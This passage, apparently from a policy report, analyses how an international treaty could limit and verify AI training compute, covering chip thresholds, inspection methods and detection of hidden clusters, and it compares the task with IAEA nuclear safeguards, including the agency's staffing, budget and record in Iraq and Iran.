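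The schedule also has gaps just below each size threshold. An owner of 9,000 chips has until day 10 but could finish a banned run in just over three days. This probably wouldn't matter much, because a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be weaker than many that people can already download. The greater risk is that owners use the time to hide chips, which is why the draft would send officials to the large sites on the first day.

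Large data centres would stay where they are, under the same owners. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move to shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. Governments could offer cheap electricity to encourage the move, and could buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret.

If a six-month takeoff had already begun, the treaty's first day in force would matter most, because the treaty would cover the laboratories leading the takeoff from that day. Inspectors wouldn't yet have good ways to check what the chips were doing, so the draft requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors can't verify.

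### Checking declared and undeclared compute

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm that an owner's chips did the job the owner declared, that the rules allow that job, and that the same chips did no other large job. They would also have to confirm that nobody has a large cluster unknown to inspectors.

To check a declared training run, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of it on chips they trust and compare the results. They could also record some of the data that passes between the owner's chips. To look for undeclared jobs, they could measure how much power the chips draw and estimate how much computing they did. If the declared jobs account for only 80% of the estimated computing, the owner would have to explain the rest.

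Such estimates have a margin of error, which is a serious problem for a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100s can do that much computation in seven hours, using 0.08% of its yearly capacity. Baker and colleagues studied rules for thousands of chips working for months, and they think external sensors suit cases where it is acceptable for a fairly small share of computation to go undeclared. Those sensors probably couldn't detect a seven-hour run.

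Inspectors could instead make large training runs physically difficult. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they answer users' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The site could still serve customers, but one isolated group would need about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. It could reach 10²² FLOP in just over two days, so inspectors would need other ways to enforce the approval line.

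Hidden clusters may be the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. With 1,000, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container and draws about as much power as any one of millions of ordinary businesses. Even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 may escape notice if their owners try to hide them, and one with 10,000 could break the training ban in three days.

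Governments would therefore rely on sales records, informants and intelligence services to find small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten think that roughly a million chips might remain untraced after a thorough search of the records. Those chips probably have many owners, but nobody could rule out that one state controls a large share. New chips are less of a problem, since governments could track each one from the factory, or stop production if they couldn't.

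The draft also allows inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. Every member of the treaty's executive council must agree to each inspection, and the only members at first are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would still learn something from the refusal. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

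### What exists and what still needs work

Governments could start with people and simple equipment. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras, intelligence agencies already watch rival states, and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues point out that a government planning to cheat usually needs many accomplices, any of whom might talk. Whether they do depends on how loyal they are, and whistleblowing may become less effective as AI takes over people's jobs.

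The technical methods need more development. Some AI chips have security features that could record what they compute, but independent researchers have repeatedly broken similar features in other products. If existing chips prove too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. External sensors would be cheaper, but precise measurements might require millions of them. Devices that record data sent between chips work best with redesigned network hardware.

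A possible shortcut is to attach a small, secure processor to each existing chip and seal both in a case that destroys the chip if opened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that developing the devices would take one to two years, and producing and fitting them another year. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chip mechanisms by late 2025 and expected good ones to take another two to five years. A fast takeoff could begin and end before then, so inspectors would need much more direct access to the chips.

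### Costs that grow with sites and with states

Each additional site needs inspectors, cameras and guards. If every site had two permanent inspectors, 500 sites would need 1,000 inspectors and 20,000 sites would need 40,000. Consolidating the chips would reduce this work. If owners moved all 20 million H100-equivalents into sites of 40,000 chips each, inspectors would have only 500 sites to cover, even though thousands of companies and universities might still own the chips.

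Consolidation doesn't reduce every cost. The number of sensors depends mainly on the number of chips, and the number of interviews depends on how many people do AI research. Governments would also have to find and move the small clusters first.

Each additional country needs its own laws, an agency to oversee researchers, protection for whistleblowers and controls on chip sales. It needs most of these even if it has only one covered cluster. Intelligence services must also watch each country for hidden chips, and watch those outside the treaty most closely.

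A treaty among fewer states would take less effort, but Scher and colleagues think the halt wouldn't last long. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years before someone in another country did. Wanting a longer halt is therefore a reason to include nearly every state, even if only two could take part in a fast takeoff.

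### Objections to the draft

The draft's greatest drawback is that it could delay better general-purpose models for decades, and those models might speed up medical research or make poor countries richer. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the delay, and that people could go on using existing models. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or that AI itself could soon help make AI safe, has much less reason to agree. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI capable of solving the safety problem might already be dangerous.

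The inspections would also expose valuable secrets. Developers would have to show officials their training code and data, and the inspectors might work for a rival state. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away and permits less intrusive checks at military sites, although that exception could also make cheating easier. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing sensitive data in a secure facility where the inspecting state controls the computers and the inspected state controls what leaves the building. Inspectors might receive only a yes or no answer.

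Critics of AI 2040 worried about state surveillance, and the same worry applies to the treaty, under which governments would track researchers as well as chips. The reply in the draft is much like Kokotajlo's, namely that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign. They hope leaders will change their minds as they learn more about the danger, and they want the technical work ready by then. Enforcement is another political obstacle. The draft allows states to sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort, with other members expected not to treat this as aggression. A nuclear-armed state might well retaliate anyway, so the threat is much more credible against weak countries than against the United States and China, the two countries that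 matter most.

The draft lets the world keep its AI chips so that people can go on using today's AI, which Scher and colleagues thought would make the treaty easier to accept. Some people who share their fears might find this too lenient. A state that seized a monitored site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, so other governments would have only weeks to notice the violation and stop it. Destroying the chips and factories, as one reader of AI 2040 preferred, would rule that out for years.

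## What nuclear inspections show about covering many states

A treaty like the 2025 draft would need inspectors in nearly every country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects on that scale. Its safeguards check that states aren't turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls these safeguards the most frequently cited model for governing AI internationally.

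The IAEA's annual report for 2024 counts 191 states with safeguards agreements. The agency applied safeguards in all of them except North Korea, where it has no access. In *Viewpoint*, Madden, an evaluator at the agency, gives a more recent figure of 192 states under safeguards. The IAEA's latest staff number is for 2023, and the budget comes from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

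| Measure | Figure | Year |
|---|---|---|
| States where the agency applied safeguards | 190 | 2024 |
| Nuclear facilities and other locations | 1,388 | 2024 |
| Inspections and other checks in the field | 3,155 | 2024 |
| Days in the field | 14,777 | 2024 |
| Safeguards staff | 848 | 2023 |
| Regular budget for verification | €171.4 million | 2026 |

The average site therefore gets fewer than 11 days of inspection a year. Between visits, the IAEA relies mainly on bookkeeping. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), it tracks all the nuclear material in a state's territory and uses seals and cameras to detect tampering. The agency describes a core group of just over 275 inspectors, which is only about a third of its staff.

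### Lighter duties for states with little nuclear material

At the end of 2024, 99 states had a small quantities protocol, which simplifies safeguards for states with little or no nuclear material. Without these protocols, the agency would have to apply its full procedures in dozens of countries where there is almost nothing to inspect.

The original version, from 1974, suspended both the state's initial report on its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to verify that report, according to the IAEA. Inspectors therefore couldn't check whether a state still qualified for the lighter rules. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text. By the end of 2024, 84 states had the new text and 15 still had the old one. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about those 15.

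An AI treaty could treat countries with few chips similarly. A government with no cluster above the treaty's limit would file a short declaration, and inspectors would keep the right to visit. But a country can acquire chips much faster than it can build a reactor. A single order of 8,000 H100s, like the Polish company's in the earlier example, could make a declaration out of date within months, so chip sellers would need to report deliveries as they happened.

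### A few states need most of the monitoring

The agency's annual report doesn't break down field days by state, but it lists cameras at 231 facilities in 33 states and remote data transmission from 167 facilities in 32 states. Neither count of states includes Taiwan. So fewer than a fifth of the states under safeguards have facilities with agency cameras. These are mostly states with large fuel cycles, the chains of plants that enrich uranium, use it in reactors and handle the spent fuel.

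If the 99 states with small quantities protocols took up almost no inspection time, the other 91 would average about 160 field days each. The states with the largest fuel cycles would get far more.

AI compute is even more concentrated, with 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. But the IAEA applies looser safeguards to states that already have nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, volunteer selected facilities for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials.

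That arrangement makes sense for a rule meant to keep weapons from spreading to more states. An AI agency that copied it would exempt more than four-fifths of the recently added compute, including that of the laboratories where a fast takeoff would most likely begin. The IAEA is therefore a better model for keeping a dangerous capability from spreading in a slow takeoff than for restraining one or two leaders in a fast one. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent for restraining leaders, since both sides had to accept inspections of their own weapons.

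### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, inspectors mainly checked the material that states had declared. Iraq was running an undeclared weapons programme, which inspectors discovered only after the Gulf War. The agency could make some improvements to inspections under its existing powers, but others required new legal authority.

The result was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must report on more of their nuclear activities, including research, uranium mining and certain imports and exports. Inspectors also get access to more places, which helps them look for undeclared material.

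Even with these powers, inspectors need a long time to rule out hidden activity. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material, and an Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material. In its report for 2025, the agency again reached the broader conclusion for 75 states, according to the EU (2026).

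An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty. Inspectors who check chips at a registered data centre learn little about whether the government has another one, so they would need powers to look elsewhere from the start. But the Additional Protocol is voluntary, and 47 of the 190 states didn't have one in force at the end of 2024. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that the most worrying states can refuse the most intrusive inspections.

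*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), one of the proposals compared earlier, is more positive about the agency's record. It credits the agency with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities in the early 2000s and finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. These cases show that inspectors can catch violations. But North Korea responded by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it later built nuclear weapons.

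Iran shows how quickly inspectors can lose access. In February 2026, it told the IAEA that acts of aggression had made normal safeguards "legally untenable" (IAEA, 2026). The agency's Director General told its board in June that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February (IAEA, 2026). According to the EU, the agency could no longer verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared. In an AI treaty, one such refusal could matter more than compliance by a hundred states with few chips, especially during a fast takeoff.

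### A rough price for inspecting data centres

Dividing the 2026 regular budget by the 1,388 sites in 2024 gives about €123,000 per site. The agency also lists work it wants to do but has no regular funding for, which would raise the total to €223.7 million, or €161,000 per site. Dividing the regular budget by 190 states gives about €900,000 per state. The costs per site and per state can't be added together because they count the same money.

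The first two rows of the table assume that inspecting an AI data centre takes as much work as inspecting the average nuclear site, and that costs rise in proportion to the number of sites. The last row assumes two permanent inspectors at each data centre. Dividing the IAEA's regular budget by 275 inspectors gives a cost of about €623,000 per inspector, which includes a share of laboratories, equipment and office staff.

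| Yearly cost | 10 data centres | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the IAEA's regular budget per site | €1.2 million | €12 million | €123 million |
| Including its unfunded work | €1.6 million | €16 million | €161 million |
| Two permanent inspectors per site | €12 million | €125 million | €1.25 billion |

The lowest figure, €1.2 million, is unrealistic. At the IAEA's average cost per employee, it would pay for about six people, and a new agency would need lawyers, engineers and a head office before its first inspection. None of the rows includes the cost of developing ways to monitor chips.

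The last row is probably more realistic for a strict limit on training. A large data centre could finish a banned run within hours, so inspectors could easily miss it with 11 days of visits a year. Reliable automatic monitoring would reduce the number of inspectors needed. Without it, 1,000 sites would need 2,000 inspectors, about seven times as many as the IAEA has. Raising the €1.25 billion would be easier than hiring the inspectors, since it is less than a tenth of OpenAI's reported cloud bill.

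If the same 1,000 data centres were spread over 50 countries instead of two, an inspection agency would carry out about as many inspections but would have to negotiate with 50 governments, any of which could later refuse access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares two ways to organise the work. In the first, an agency modelled on the IAEA would monitor firms and computing clusters, and might inspect them itself. In the second, which Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, an international body would certify each country's own regulation.

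Under certification, the international body would assess 50 national regulators instead of 1,000 sites. This could work well against companies that break the rules, because the regulators have a reason to catch them, but it would work badly if a government wanted its own laboratory to cheat, because it would also control the regulator.

The IAEA's finances suggest that an inspectorate's budget may also fail to keep up with its work. The agency proposed raising its budget by 3.8% a year to match rising prices, but member states agreed to keep it at the same amount in euros through 2027. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) described a growing workload, strained budgets and an increasing reliance on voluntary contributions to improve its capabilities. If the world's compute tripled in a year, an AI agency with a fixed budget would have a third as much money per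 unit of compute. Fees on chip sales would be one way to make its income grow with its work.

### How chips differ from uranium

AI is easier to inspect in some respects because very few firms make advanced chips and the largest data centres are visible from space. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that verification could be made about as manageable as in nuclear arms control. As *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises the argument, this would require governments to focus on things they can check, such as chips, and to develop the methods and institutions in advance.

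The same review, citing Sastry and colleagues, lists two weaknesses in the comparison. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium, and nuclear technology has no direct equivalent to releasing a model's weights. Nuclear bookkeeping works because material taken from a plant leaves a shortfall, but copying a model leaves the original in place, and the records of chip use may still be correct.

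American companies own most of the world's AI chips and use them for many ordinary purposes, so inspectors would see the private work of these companies and their customers. The owners would have commercial reasons to resist inspections, even if their governments had signed the treaty.

Permitted and forbidden computing also look alike from outside. Enriching uranium can leave particles that inspectors find years later. At the end of 2024, the IAEA was still asking Iran to explain uranium particles at two undeclared locations. A training run leaves no such trace in the building. Hickey (2024), also covered in the review, draws on a US-Soviet missile treaty to argue that permitted and restricted AI systems should be made easier to tell apart. One way would be to use the data centres described earlier, which can serve customers but can't easily train large models.

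*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* objects that an inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one, but judging what an advanced AI can do may require an inspector about as capable as the AI. This is a strong objection to rules based on capability, but a weaker one to limits on chips or training compute, which inspectors can measure physically.

Better training methods would make compute limits outdated, so an AI agency would have to keep lowering them, and each reduction would bring in more sites. By contrast, the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount doesn't shrink each year.

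The amount to inspect also grows much faster for AI compute than for nuclear material. The material under IAEA safeguards increased by about 2% from 2023 to 2024, while the world's AI compute has more than tripled each year.

Other precedents may fit some of these problems better. Ansari also considers the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls the ingredients of weapons, and the rules that make banks check their customers. Chemical plants are a useful comparison because many are privately owned and make ordinary products with materials that could also go into weapons. Bank rules resemble the American export rule on remote access, which requires data centres to know who their customers are. Ansari cites a comparison in which Vermeer found that no single model fits AI perfectly.

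### Decades of building, months of takeoff

The IAEA's founding statute took effect in 1957, and the agency's first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. It agreed on the model text of the Additional Protocol in 1997, about six years after discovering Iraq's programme. Those six years were twice as long as a three-year takeoff. Each state then had to accept the protocol separately, and 27 years later 143 had it in force.

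An AI agency could move faster than the IAEA did if governments were frightened enough, and could learn from its mistakes. But in a six-month takeoff, it would have little time even to hire and train inspectors. Governments would have to use whatever agreements, staff and equipment they already had, probably at a few data centres in one or two countries.

A three-year takeoff would give governments time to set up an agency and inspect the largest sites, but perhaps not to bring in every country or correct a serious gap in the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests letting an AI agency's responsibilities grow gradually, as the IAEA's did. Starting with a few very large data centres would be practical, provided the treaty already let inspectors look for undeclared sites and allowed the size limit to be lowered without new ratifications.

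Governments might also get more states to join early by offering something in return. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament. An AI treaty could similarly offer chips or access to advanced models to states that accept inspections. That offer would be most valuable before takeoff, while states without large data centres still need foreign chips and the leading countries can still promise to share what they build.
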